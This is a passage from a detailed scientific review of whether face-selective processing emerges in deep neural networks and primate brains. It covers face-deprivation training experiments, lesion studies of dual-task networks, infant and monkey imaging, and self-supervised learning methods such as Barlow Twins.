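Xu and colleagues then looked for face-selective channels in the fifth layer, averaging each channel's response over all positions. A channel qualified if it responded significantly more to faces than to whichever of the 204 object categories drew its strongest response. The deprived AlexNet had two such channels and the normal one had four. Five more deprived networks, trained from new random weights, had one or two each.

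With 256 channels and 205 categories, an average category would come first in about 1.25 channels, before the significance test removes any. One or two face channels is therefore roughly an average share. Faces got that share fairly reliably across the repeats, but the paper gives no counts for other categories, so we can't tell whether faces get more channels than clocks or bowling pins.

The preferences were also much weaker after deprivation. On average, the two channels responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the runner-up category, against 3.63 times in the normal network, where the best channel reached 6.66. (This is a harsher yardstick than the 2:1 rule, which compares faces with the average non-face.) Xu and colleagues also measured how broadly each channel responds across categories:

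S = (average response)² ÷ (average of the squared responses)

S is 1 for a channel that responds equally to everything and close to 0 for one that responds to a single category. The deprived network's face channels averaged 0.71, compared with 0.25 for the normal network's. So the deprived channels responded to many categories, but somewhat more strongly to faces.

The face pictures came from a different photo collection than the objects, which alone could have produced a small preference for faces. The researchers therefore also tested the channels on pictures of faces and tools from a standard human fMRI localiser. The channels in every deprived network still responded more to faces than to tools. The photo collection is therefore less likely to explain the preference, though comparing faces only with tools is a weak test.

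Turning faces upside down had no significant effect on the deprived network's two channels, whereas the normal network's top two responded more to upright faces. Xu and colleagues see this as the loss of a hallmark of face processing, since people also recognise upright faces better. A simpler possibility is that the deprived channels respond to features that inversion preserves, such as a rounded outline or the texture of skin. Baek's untrained units preferred upright faces, but each was a single unit tied to one position in the image, whereas averaging a channel over all positions discards much of the information about where the parts of a face are.

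Finally, Xu and colleagues compared the networks with human brains, using the face channels' responses to 18 eight-minute video clips to predict fMRI recordings of people watching the same clips. Both networks' channels predicted activity in the brain's face regions, but the deprived network's did so slightly less well. The gap in the share of variance explained was larger in the FFA (0.023) than in the occipital face area (0.004), a region further back that deals more with the parts of a face. The researchers infer that exposure to faces mainly helps with processing them as wholes, but differences this small are weak support for that conclusion.

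### The animals seem to have stayed in

The screening rules did not list dogs, cats or birds, and ImageNet has many dog categories. The face channel that Yosinski and colleagues observed also responded to a cat and to lions, so a filter shaped by animal faces could plausibly respond to human ones. The screening may have removed some animal pictures by accident, but probably far from all of them.

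The network had therefore trained without human faces, but probably with tens of thousands of animal faces. This considerably weakens the paper's main claim. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network can assemble a representation of faces from the features of unrelated objects. They may be right, but their results could also be explained by the network having learned about animal faces, which are similar to human ones.

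This objection is partly answered by the comparison images. The researchers removed only human, primate and cartoon faces from their 204 comparison categories, so these probably included animals, and the two channels still responded more to people. But animal pictures usually show the whole body, while face datasets show faces close up. Testing the channels on close-ups of dogs would be easy and informative, though training a network without any animals would be better.

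### Baek's training experiment

Baek and colleagues also trained AlexNets without faces but, unlike Xu and colleagues, compared them with untrained networks. They trained some networks on the 500 categories without recognisable faces, some on ordinary ImageNet, and some on ordinary ImageNet plus a 1,001st category labelled as faces. They pooled the face units of ten networks of each kind.

Training without faces lowered the units' selectivity index. Given the reported effect size, a face unit from an untrained network would have a higher index than a unit from the face-reduced network in about 84 of 100 random pairings. Baek and colleagues note that this fits the loss of face selectivity in monkeys raised without faces.

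Training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains hundreds of thousands of faces, also lowered the face-selectivity index, whereas a monkey that grows up among faces gains selectivity. The untrained unit would have the higher index in about 91 of 100 pairings, so this drop was if anything more consistent. Only the network trained with a labelled face category improved on the untrained one, and the gain was modest, with the trained unit scoring higher in about 63 of 100 pairings. That category consisted of the face pictures used elsewhere in the study, so familiarity with the test images may explain part of the improvement. A network trained with a "face" label also does not count as free of face-specific priors, even in the weakest sense.

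All three kinds of training also reduced the number of face units. Untrained networks had about 427 each, compared with about 245 after training without faces and about 360 after each of the other two kinds. Baek and colleagues think that training with labelled faces sharpens the strongly tuned units and prunes the weak ones. Their detection results support this, since a classifier using the face units of these networks detected faces better than one using the face units of untrained networks, even though it had fewer units to use. Detection got worse after training without faces.

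### Where the two experiments clash

Both groups found that weak face selectivity remains after training on pictures without human faces. Their results differ for training on ordinary ImageNet. In Xu's experiment, the normal network's face channels were far more selective than the deprived network's. In Baek's, ordinary training did not obviously increase selectivity, which ended lower than it started. Prince and colleagues found that training doubled the strength of category preferences, which is closer to Xu's result.

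Much of the conflict probably comes from what each group counted. Baek counted single units that responded more to faces than to five other categories. Xu counted whole channels, each containing 169 units, that responded more to faces than to 204 other categories. If ordinary training produces a few highly face-selective channels and hundreds of weakly selective units in other channels, Xu's average would cover only the highly selective channels, while Baek's would be pulled down by the weak units that passed its more lenient test.

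The pictures may also contribute to the disagreement. Baek's greyscale cut-outs look very different from the colour photographs in ImageNet. A trained network's filters have adapted to those photographs and might respond poorly to the cut-outs, whereas random filters aren't adapted to any kind of picture. Running both measures on the same trained and untrained AlexNets, with both sets of pictures, would show how much of the disagreement comes from these differences in method.

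Neither group separated the effect of removing faces from the effect of removing the other content lost with them. Baek's face-reduced set had half as many categories as ordinary ImageNet, and Xu's had about half as many pictures. Removing the faces will also have removed many pictures of clothing and musical instruments.

### Monkeys raised by people in masks

*Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) describes infant monkeys raised for 6 to 24 months without seeing any face. When first shown photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces to other things and could tell individual faces apart. Each monkey then spent a month seeing either only human faces or only monkey faces. The monkeys soon became good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen, but had marked difficulty regaining this ability for the other species. Sugita concluded that monkeys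 can process faces without any experience of them, and that seeing faces then narrows this ability.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They raised three macaques by hand in a curtained-off part of a larger monkey room, and the carers wore welders' masks. The animals could hear and smell other monkeys, had toys and furry surrogates, and played with their carers several times a day. They saw no faces except during short test sessions, which totalled at most two hours a week.

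In normally raised macaques, face patches emerge over the first five or six months, and every control monkey had them by about 200 days. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent face responses or none. Their maps of face responses had a correlation of 0.66 between scans, against 0.86 in the controls, but this similarity came from a consistent preference for objects. When the researchers excluded the parts of the cortex that preferred objects, the correlation fell to 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, compared with 0.72 in the controls.

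The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual cortex looked normal, with patches for bodies, scenes and hands in the usual places, though their hand patches were larger than the controls'. When they freely viewed pictures containing both faces and hands, they looked more at the hands, while the control monkeys looked more at the faces. This makes sense because the deprived monkeys had seen their carers' hands but not their faces.

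Arcaro and colleagues also dispute Sugita's results. They point out that Sugita's deprived monkeys looked at faces more than objects on average, but that the difference was statistically significant only in the control animals. They say the same was true of telling faces apart. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, still takes Sugita's experiment as evidence of an inborn response to faces, although a non-significant preference in a few animals is weak evidence either way.

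Differences in the monkeys' age at testing may explain some of this conflict. Arcaro and colleagues showed the deprived monkeys no pictures of faces before 90 days of age, to avoid exposing them to faces too early. The review cites other work on rhesus macaques raised without faces that supports a coarse representation of faces at three weeks. Both findings would be consistent with an inborn preference that fades by three months unless experience with faces reinforces it.

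### Withered or never formed

The patches may be missing because they need experience to form, or because monkeys are born with something like them that disappears without use. Arcaro and colleagues consider the second possibility but find it unconvincing. They argue that nobody has found face patches at birth, and that an inborn bias that disappears without experience is hard to tell apart from learning. Two of the researchers, Arcaro and Livingstone, add in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) that later exposure to faces never made the deprived monkeys' face regions as strong as those of normally raised animals. They think that either a critical period had passed or the monkeys' visual diet still differed too much.

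Researchers can measure a network's face units before training begins. In Baek's face-reduced training, the networks began with about 427 face units each and ended with about 245, which were less selective. There are still doubts about whether the untrained units really prefer faces, but if newborn monkeys have anything like them, learning about other things could weaken it. However, the face units also declined during training on pictures full of faces, so a decline after deprivation doesn't prove that the missing category caused it. Arcaro's control monkeys are therefore essential, because they gained face patches over the same period.

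Brain scans also measure something coarser than a single network unit. A face patch contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and Arcaro and Livingstone note that face-selective neurons have been recorded in 5.5-week-old macaques, months before patches appear in fMRI. A deprived monkey could therefore have face cells scattered through its cortex without a patch. If 0.58% of its cells preferred faces, as in Baek's untrained networks, and they were evenly spread, fMRI would almost certainly miss them. Arcaro's finding of no patches and Xu's finding of two channels therefore differ less than they seem to.

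The monkeys are born with a map in which neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points in the cortex, even in the regions that later become face patches. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest that face cells develop in the part of this map that represents the centre of view, where infants keep seeing faces. That would explain how patches appear in the same places in every animal without inborn knowledge of faces. Neither Xu's experiment nor Baek's tests this, since their networks have no equivalent of eye movements.

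Face selectivity that survives deprivation is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues' network had no inborn face mechanism and developed face channels anyway, so a learner can get a weak face preference without such a mechanism. Xu and colleagues argue that this counts against inborn face mechanisms, but a monkey might still have one.

### People who have never seen

People born blind have never seen a face, but they know their own by touch and may know those of people close to them. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* describes brain scans of congenitally blind people taken while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Part of the fusiform gyrus, which contains the FFA, responded selectively to the faces. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution activates regions*, trained congenitally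 blind adults to recognise faces from sounds, using a system that converts images into audio. In their study too, the fusiform gyrus responded preferentially to the trained faces.

These results are hard to explain if face selectivity comes only from the statistics of images. Something other than vision must direct information about faces to that part of the brain, perhaps its connections to regions that deal with touch or with other people. But blind adults have spent decades among people, and Arbel's participants also had explicit training, so the results don't show that anyone is born with a face region. Arcaro and Livingstone point out that the map of visual space also persists in people born blind. That map could still determine where the face region forms, even if the information about faces doesn't come through vision.

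### The first months of life

Researchers cannot raise children without faces, so they try to scan infants before they have seen many. Kobylkov and Vallortigara cite scalp recordings from babies one to four days old that showed a selective response to face-like patterns. The experimenters traced part of the response to the cortex, though scalp recordings locate a signal only roughly. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, an early fMRI study of nine babies aged three to eight months, reported face-preferring and scene-preferring regions arranged much as in adults.

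Of these, *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* is the largest fMRI study of infants' face responses. Kosakowski and colleagues combined two datasets to get usable scans from 65 infants, who watched videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. In those aged two to five months, three regions already responded more to faces than to each of the other categories: the site of the FFA, a region in the superior temporal sulcus that processes expressions and gaze, and part of the medial prefrontal cortex involved in thinking about other people. The occipital face area did not yet do so.

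The evidence for the younger infants is weaker than one would expect from the headline number. The analysis of separate regions used 37 scanning sessions, 19 of them from the younger group. At the site of the FFA, the younger infants' response to faces exceeded their response to objects by about two standard errors, just enough to pass the researchers' one-sided test.

Arcaro and Livingstone are sceptical of earlier infant results of this kind. They suspect that videos of faces and scenes differ in where and how much they move, and that early "face" responses reflect this difference. In their own infant macaques, some regions responded more to videos of faces than of scenes, but none responded more to faces than to objects until later. Kosakowski compared faces with objects and bodies, which addresses part of the criticism, but movement in the videos remains a possible explanation.

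At the Vision Sciences Society symposium *The development of categorical object representations* (2023), Kosakowski used the prefrontal result to argue against the idea that infants learn vision from the bottom up. If a social region responds to faces at two to four months, she argued, social and visual regions probably develop in parallel. An ordinary vision network has no counterpart to those social regions.

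Other categories also appear this early. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) reports scene-selective regions in infants aged two to nine months, before they can move around by themselves. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) obtained usable scans from 101 two-month-olds who looked at pictures from 12 familiar categories. Activity patterns in the babies' high-level visual cortex already distinguished categories, and they separated animate from inanimate things even after the researchers accounted for size, colour and simple shape. That separation was nearly three times as strong at nine months.

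A deep network's responses to the same pictures resembled the babies' brain activity. O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that the features infants use can be learned from the statistics of what they see. If that is right, an early face response needs no special explanation, since babies see faces more than almost anything else. The researchers did not test this directly, because they left faces out of their pictures on the grounds that humans may have special machinery for them. As in Xu's training set, though, the anim pictures probably included some faces. A rubber duck was among the objects that grouped with the animals at two months, at nine months and in adults.

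## Networks trained to recognise both faces and objects

Babies have to learn to tell people apart, which neither Baek's networks nor Xu's had to do during their main training. A brain that learns this while also learning to recognise cups and dogs could in principle use the same cells for everything, but the human brain seems to use largely separate cells for faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on both tasks is enough to produce this separation in a network that starts without it.

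### One task per network

They began by training separate VGG-16 networks, some to identify people and others to name objects. They then tested each network on people and object categories it had not been trained on. For each test, they froze the network's weights, ran the new pictures through it and trained a linear classifier on the responses. A linear classifier only weighs and adds up these responses, so it does well only if they already largely separate the different people or object categories.

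| Network | New people identified | New objects identified |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on faces | 82.2% | 17.3% |
| Trained on objects | 29.3% | 74.1% |

Each network scored more than 50 percentage points below the other on the task it wasn't trained on. The two tasks have nearly opposite requirements. To name a chair, a network has to ignore most of the differences between chairs. To identify a person, it has to detect small differences between faces, which all share the same basic layout, while ignoring changes in lighting and pose that may alter the image far more than those differences do.

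### The clash with Xu's result

Dobs's 29.3% is hard to reconcile with Xu's identification results, which were above 65% for both the face-deprived AlexNet and the ordinary one. The ordinary AlexNet is the closer match to Dobs's object network, since both were trained to name objects in ImageNet and neither was trained to identify people. The lack of faces in the deprived network's training therefore can't explain the gap between the two studies.

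Comparing the methods suggests an explanation that neither paper gives. Xu and colleagues trained the large classifier on 250 photographs of each person, and it included a layer of 4,096 new units that could learn new combinations of features useful for faces. So by the time of the test, the "face-deprived" network had in effect gained a face-trained layer.

Dobs's linear classifier could not build such a layer, and it was trained on far fewer photographs. In an identification test of this kind, Lado and Dobs used ten photographs of each of 100 people, nine for training and one for testing. Xu's classifier had almost 28 times as many per person.

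Both results can therefore be right. An object-trained network probably keeps a lot of information about who is in a picture, but extracting it takes a large classifier and thousands of labelled faces. Swapping the two readouts would test this. If Xu's networks still scored above 65% with a linear classifier and nine photographs per person, the explanation would be wrong. The next possible cause to check would be the photographs, which came from different collections and may differ in difficulty.

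Dobs's test seems to be the better measure of what a network has learned about faces. It is also closer to what people do, since they can learn to recognise a new face from fewer than 250 photographs.

### One network for both tasks

Dobs and colleagues then trained a single VGG-16 on both tasks at once, with 1,714 people to identify and 423 kinds of object to name, or 2,137 labels in all. About half of the training pictures showed faces.

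Katharina Dobs's network had one pathway, and nothing in its design assigned some filters to faces and others to objects. Its labels were not sorted into people and things either. "We never told the system that some of those are faces," Dobs said in Michalowski's article *An optimized solution for face recognition* (2022). Modellers often do build this kind of division into a network. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (2024) describes earlier work in which networks with two separate pathways had an advantage when processing both what objects were and where they were.

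The dual-task network did almost as well on each task as the network trained on that task alone. This result doesn't show whether its filters serve both tasks or have divided into two groups, one for each. Gupta and Dobs (2025) report in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* that training on both kinds of task also seems to produce a counterpart of pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in objects.

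### Finding the division with lesions

To tell these apart, Dobs and colleagues lesioned each filter in turn and measured the loss on both tasks. They then ranked the filters by importance for faces and, separately, by importance for objects. Next, they switched off the top fifth of the face ranking together and tested the network on both tasks, then did the same with the top fifth of the object ranking. In the last convolutional layer, a fifth is about 102 of the 512 filters.

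Removing the face filters from that layer greatly impaired face recognition and impaired object recognition much less. Removing the object filters did the reverse. Neurologists value this pattern, called a double dissociation, because a one-way result is easy to misread. If damage hurt only face recognition, faces might just be harder to recognise and so suffer first from any damage. That can't explain why other damage hurts object recognition and mostly spares face recognition. The patient CK, who recognised faces but not objects, and people with prosopagnosia form a similar pair.

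A later study of the same network gives an idea of the size of the damage. In Miao and Dobs (2025), *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, lesioning the face filters cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%, and lesioning the object filters cut accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%. (The paper puts the first loss at 59.8 points, but the two accuracies differ by 62.1.)

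Dobs and colleagues summarised the division in each layer with a segregation index:

index = (loss on the filters' own task − loss on the other task) ÷ (sum of the two losses)

If lesioning the face filters reduces performance by 70% on faces and 10% on objects, the index is (70 − 10) ÷ (70 + 10) = 0.75. If the loss on faces is only twice the loss on objects, the index is 1/3. An index of 0 means that the lesion impairs both tasks equally, and 1 means that it doesn't affect the other task.

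The overall size of the damage cancels out of this formula. Losses of 7% and 1% also give 0.75, so a high index could describe filters that hardly affect accuracy, but the large drops in accuracy rule that out here.

This index has the same form as the ratio used to measure face selectivity, but it compares losses in performance instead of responses. Dobs uses "face filter" to mean a filter that the network needs for identifying people, even if it doesn't respond more to faces than to other things. Lado and Dobs found only a weak match between these two properties in the same network.

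The index rose through the layers to 0.75 in the last convolutional layer, where a lesion damaged the filters' own task about seven times as much as the other task. The two tasks largely shared the early layers. That makes sense if early filters respond to edges and textures, which help with any picture, while later filters respond to larger patterns that suit one task. Michalowski notes that the brain has a similar arrangement, with general-purpose processing first and face-specific processing later.

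### Could any two tasks produce this?

Dobs and colleagues tested whether their procedure creates the segregation it measures. They select the filters whose loss most impairs face recognition, which could by itself explain why losing those filters impairs face recognition more than object recognition. When they split categories at random into two "tasks" and ran the same analysis, the index was 0.01. Selecting filters by the damage their loss causes therefore doesn't produce segregation when the two tasks are alike.

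The segregation seems to depend much more on the difference between the tasks than on the difference between the picture collections. The face and object pictures came from different collections, and differences in framing, background and image quality could also have caused segregation if the network devoted separate filters to each style of photograph. But a network trained on one task with pictures from two datasets showed little segregation.

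Neither control shows that faces are special. Testing that requires other categories that also have a demanding task of their own, and Dobs and colleagues tried food and cars. The index reached 0.80 for food and 0.56 for cars, which correspond to damage ratios of 9 to 1 and 3.5 to 1. The ratio for faces was 7 to 1.

Food separated from other objects at least as cleanly as faces did. The small gap between 0.80 and 0.75 is only weak evidence of a general difference, because the result presumably depends on how many categories a network learns, how hard they are and how the pictures look. But if faces separated because they are faces, they should have separated clearly better than food, and they did not. Researchers have since found responses to food in the human visual cortex too.

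A network trained to tell car models apart develops partly separate filters for cars. This suggests that a separate system might be efficient for cars but still not develop in most brains, because most people never learn to distinguish large numbers of car models.

Specialised filters also appear in networks trained on a single task. *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* (2026) reports that in networks trained on a small subset of ImageNet, a few channels carried nearly all of the statistical link between the network's features and the labels. The networks depended on these channels, which appeared again in repeated training runs. Although this is concentration within one task rather than a division between two, it makes it less remarkable that 102 of 512 filters can matter so much for faces.

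### When specialisation arises

Dobs's experiments show that some pairs of tasks lead a network to split into separate parts and others don't, but a VGG-16 is too large and slow to train to test every condition that might be responsible. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used much smaller networks so that they could vary these conditions. Each network had two modules, groups of units with dense connections within each group and fewer between them. The network received two handwritten digits and had to report one of them if both were odd or both were even, and the other otherwise.

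In one version, each module received only one digit. The modules could then divide the work neatly, with each recognising its own digit and passing on a single piece of information, whether the digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules that were actually present, and measured how modular the wiring was with a standard formula:

Q = (1 − p) ÷ (2 × (1 + p))

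Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when none do. With one connection in nine, Q is 0.4, which network scientists would call very modular. Even then, each module specialised only weakly in its own digit. Specialisation rose sharply only when hardly any connections were left. Three measures of specialisation, including one much like Dobs's lesions, gave broadly similar results.

Specialisation also required the two tasks to be separable. The modules didn't specialise when the two digits tended to be the same, so that recognising one revealed the other. Specialisation was stronger when the two inputs came from different sets of letters. Dobs's random split fits this well, since two random sets of categories need much the same features, while faces and objects do not.

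The other condition was limited capacity, which seems a worse match for Dobs's network. When both modules received both digits, which is closer to Dobs's design, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both digits alone. A VGG-16 has well over 100 million weights, so it seems unlikely to be that limited. Perhaps learning 2,137 labels was enough to use up its capacity, or perhaps tasks as different as recognising faces and objects separate even when a network has capacity to spare.

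The two studies also looked for specialisation in different places. Béna and Goodman looked only in the two modules they had built, and they acknowledge that they could have missed specialised groups of units spread across both. Dobs and colleagues looked for important filters anywhere in a layer. A network can have a clear division of labour between groups of units that don't match its modules, and only Dobs's method would find it.

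The face filters in a layer of a VGG-16 have no meaningful spatial arrangement, because the order of the filters is arbitrary. This limits comparisons with the FFA, which is a particular place in the brain. Dobs's result may help explain why the brain has cells devoted to faces, but it doesn't explain why those cells lie together.

### Does the network need its face filters?

Kanwisher, who worked with Dobs on the study, told Michalowski that the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like." That could mean separate filters are the only good solution, or merely one that training readily reaches. To test this, Miao and Dobs damaged the trained dual-task network and then retrained it.

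In some runs, the researchers set the face filters of the last convolutional layer to zero only at the start of retraining, so that the filters could recover. In others, they kept them at zero throughout. In both cases, the network regained its original accuracy on faces if the retraining included faces. It also recovered fully when they permanently disabled both the face filters and the object filters. The original face filters are therefore essential to the network as first trained, but retraining can make other filters replace them.

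The network did not relearn faces by taking over the object filters. After it had relearned faces with the face filters disabled, lesioning the original object filters still harmed object recognition about as much as before. When the damaged filters were allowed to recover, the network came to depend on the object filters again to much the same degree. It returned to the original face filters more fully when it relearned both tasks than when it relearned faces alone, which Miao and Dobs attribute to stronger competition between the tasks.

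Miao and Dobs did not identify which filters took over face recognition, so they can't say whether a new specialised group formed or whether many filters shared the task. A new group would strongly support Kanwisher's view, because segregation would have returned even without its original site. If many filters shared the task, that would mean a network can do both tasks well with much less segregation. Miao and Dobs had also disabled filters in only one layer, and the layers before it were free to adjust.

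### The training supplied an interest in faces

Kanwisher told Michalowski, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." This is true of the architecture, which had no face template or dedicated pathway, but the training emphasised faces: four out of five labels were the identities of people, half the pictures were of faces, and every confusion between two people counted as an error to correct. The network therefore could not treat the people in its photographs as background, as a network trained only to name objects can.

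Dobs's network therefore fails even the weakest condition applied to the other networks, that no label should name a face. The experiment is good evidence that a learner who has to recognise individuals will tend to develop separate machinery for it even if none is built in, but it is not evidence that a learner with no special interest in people would do so.

Dobs and colleagues reply that a baby may get its face task from something much simpler than an inborn face region. If infants prefer to look at faces early in life, they will see a great many of them and can learn to recognise faces from that experience. Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2024), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, cite studies in which babies spent about a quarter of their waking time in the first year looking at faces seen from the front.

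The reply is reasonable, but a preference for looking at faces is itself a face-specific prior. The explanation is still simpler, because only a bias in where babies look has to be inborn, rather than a whole recognition system. Even that bias would be unnecessary if babies saw enough faces just through close contact with their carers.

Dobs's dual-task network received the correct identity with every photograph. Exposure alone wouldn't give a baby these labels. A baby gets weaker information about identity, perhaps from a familiar voice or from the fact that a person in view usually remains the same person from one second to the next. Because the network was trained with labels, it is not evidence about whether training without them can lead to similar results.

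### Testing the expertise hypothesis

Supporters of the expertise hypothesis would argue that a network trained to identify 1,714 people has expertise in faces, so its "face filters" might detect fine distinctions within any familiar class of similar things.

Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023) argue in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis* that such sharing would be a poor strategy. If the face system were well suited to telling cars apart, a face-trained network should be a good starting point for training a car expert. But they found that networks trained on ordinary object categories were a better starting point for fine discrimination than networks trained on faces. Yovel and colleagues, describing this result together with their own earlier work, add that a face network needed more of its layers retrained to reach a similar level.

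This argument is strong as a claim about efficiency but weaker as a claim about brains. Evolution and development don't always produce the most efficient arrangement. A network trained only on faces is also a questionable model of the human face system, which develops in a brain that also processes everything else we see.

Yovel and colleagues studied another part of the debate, the inversion effect. Turning pictures upside down harms people's recognition of faces more than their recognition of other objects. In 1986, Rhea Diamond and Susan Carey reported that inversion harmed dog experts' recognition of dogs as much as it harms recognition of faces, and a later study found the same effect for budgerigars in people who could tell individual birds apart. Both sides of the debate had assumed that equal inversion effects would be evidence of a shared mechanism. Yovel and colleagues doubted this,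 because inversion might impair two separate systems for the same reason.

They started with a VGG-16 trained on 500 categories of inanimate object, then trained each of several copies further on one kind of recognition: kinds of object, species of bird, individual people or individual birds. To test a network, they showed it pairs of pictures from the same class or from different classes and measured how similar its responses to the two pictures were. A better network more reliably gives same-class pairs higher similarity scores than different-class pairs. They ran the test with both upright and inverted pictures.

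The table gives the size of the inversion effect in each network for the kind of picture it was trained on, in units of the standard deviation across 30 batches of picture pairs. The networks in one set each learned 260 classes, and those in the other each learned 30, the number of individual birds available.

| What the network learned to recognise | 260 classes | 30 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 5.94 | 7.34 |
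| Individual birds | not tested | 4.79 |
| Species of bird | 2.67 | 2.93 |
| Kinds of object | 2.53 | 1.84 |

Inversion caused a large drop in performance on individual birds, which did not differ significantly from the drop for faces. The drop for birds appeared only in the network trained on individual birds, just as the drop for faces appeared only in the face network. An inversion effect similar in size to the one for faces can therefore arise in a network that has never learned to identify a face. Yovel and colleagues think the effect occurs because the network becomes closely tuned to fine details in upright images, and this tuning does not carry over to inverted images, which it never trained on.

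They also conclude that the amount of practice doesn't explain why inversion affects faces more than objects, since the pattern was much the same with 30 classes as with 260. All of these networks began with the same long training on objects, which gave the object network a head start. This is less of a concern because a further pair of networks, trained from scratch on 1,000 classes of faces or objects, also showed a larger inversion effect for faces.

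The 30 batches all came from one trained network per condition, so the figures measure how stable the effect is across pictures, not how much it would vary across training runs. The larger problem is that each network was designed to specialise in one domain, so none could use one mechanism for both faces and birds. The experiment shows that equal inversion effects don't require a shared mechanism, but Yovel and colleagues accept that the brain may still use one.

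A network trained on objects, faces and individual birds together would come closer to settling this. If lesioning its face filters also badly impaired its ability to tell birds apart, that would support the expertise hypothesis in the kind of model its critics use. If the network used separate filters for birds, it would match Yovel and colleagues' prediction that human bird experts have a separate patch of cortex for individual birds. To suggest that such patches can form, they cite a region for Pokémon characters reported in adults who had played the games heavily as children.

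Brain data also offer some support for the face-specific view. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) trained networks to reproduce the responses of single regions of the human visual cortex, without training them on any recognition task. The network fitted to the FFA identified faces better than those fitted to other regions and better than a comparison network that had learned a task. The FFA's responses evidently contain much of the information needed to tell people apart. Expertise theorists could accept that and still ask how well the same network would identify cars if it were fitted to the responses of a car expert.

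## Networks trained without labels

### A face neuron from YouTube

The best-known early face detector learned without labels is slightly older than AlexNet. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights on unlabeled frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network was an autoencoder, which turns an image into a set of responses and then rebuilds the image from them. Training reduced the difference between the original and rebuilt images, plus a penalty for having many groups of units active at once. This penalty tends to put similar features in the same group, so the group keeps responding when a pattern shifts or changes a little.

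To look for a neuron that detects faces, the researchers ran 37,000 test pictures through the trained network: 13,026 faces from a face dataset and random ImageNet pictures for the rest. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, counted every picture that activated the neuron above the threshold as a face, and kept the highest accuracy. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly. Always answering "no face" would be correct for 64.8%, so the neuron made about half as many mistakes.

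Choosing the best of many neurons on the same pictures used to score it inflates the score. The inflation seems small, because the best neuron in the same network before training reached only 67.0%. The best of 100,000 random patches of the training images, used as simple templates, scored 74.0%, so a single well-chosen template achieves more than half of the trained neuron's advantage over guessing. The faces also came from a different collection than the other pictures, so the neuron may have responded partly to how subjects are framed in that collection.

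Le and colleagues also tried face deprivation, years before Xu and colleagues did it with AlexNet. They removed every training image in which a face-detection program found a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron's score dropped to 72.5%, 9.2 points below the original and 5.5 above the untrained network. Most of the gain from training therefore depended on faces in the images. The rest could come from faces the program missed or from animals. Faces had this effect even though the program found them in fewer than 3% of patches sampled from the training images.

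The network also had a neuron that detected cat faces with 74.8% accuracy and one that detected human bodies with 76.7% accuracy, on tests with the same proportion of positive pictures. Accuracy was higher for human faces, but the tests used different pictures, so the difference is weak evidence that the network detected human faces better.

### Learning to tell images apart

An autoencoder has to keep whatever it needs to rebuild the image, including the wallpaper behind a person. Most later work uses contrastive learning, which doesn't require this. In SimCLR, a common version, the network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of one photograph and less similar outputs for copies of different photographs. Without the second requirement, the network could succeed by giving the same output for every image.

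Prince and colleagues trained their main network with a related method, which Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, introduced. It has four steps:

1. The program takes a batch of photographs and makes two distorted copies of each. It always crops and resizes them, and sometimes also flips them, changes their colours, turns them grey or blurs them.
2. The same network processes both copies and produces a long list of output values for each.
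3. For every pair of outputs i and j, the program calculates the correlation C_ij between output i for the first copies and output j for the second copies, across the whole batch.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce a loss:

loss = Σ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ (C_ij)², with i ≠ j in the second sum

The first sum is zero when each output responds in the same way to both copies of a photograph. The second is zero when different outputs are uncorrelated, so that they don't repeat the same information. For example, suppose a network has two outputs, with C_11 = 0.9, C_22 = 0.8, C_12 = 0.3 and C_21 = 0.2. The first sum is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 and the second is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Zbontar and colleagues multiplied the second sum by λ = 0.005, which would make it almost irrelevant in this example. It can matter more in their network, which had 8,192 outputs, because the first sum then has 8,192 terms and the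 second has about 67 million.

Both parts of the loss are needed for high accuracy. When the researchers trained a network on the full loss and then added a linear classifier, it classified 71.4% of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy fell to 57.3% with only the first sum and to 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 categories, with only the second.

Neither SimCLR nor Barlow Twins uses categories, but their training plausibly explains why category-like features appear anyway. Two copies of a terrier photograph may share few pixel values after cropping, blurring and colour changes, but both still show wiry fur and perhaps part of a muzzle. To match them, the network needs features that respond to fur and muzzles under all these changes. It also has to represent 1.2 million photographs with a few thousand units per layer, too few to reserve one for each. A unit that responds to two eyes above a muzzle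 is useful because it separates thousands of photographs from the rest. Similar-looking things then get similar outputs, even though the training doesn't explicitly require this.

Prince and colleagues conclude that faces, bodies, scenes and written words must look especially distinctive among natural photographs. If so, a learner could come to treat faces as a category because of how they look, without any interest in people.

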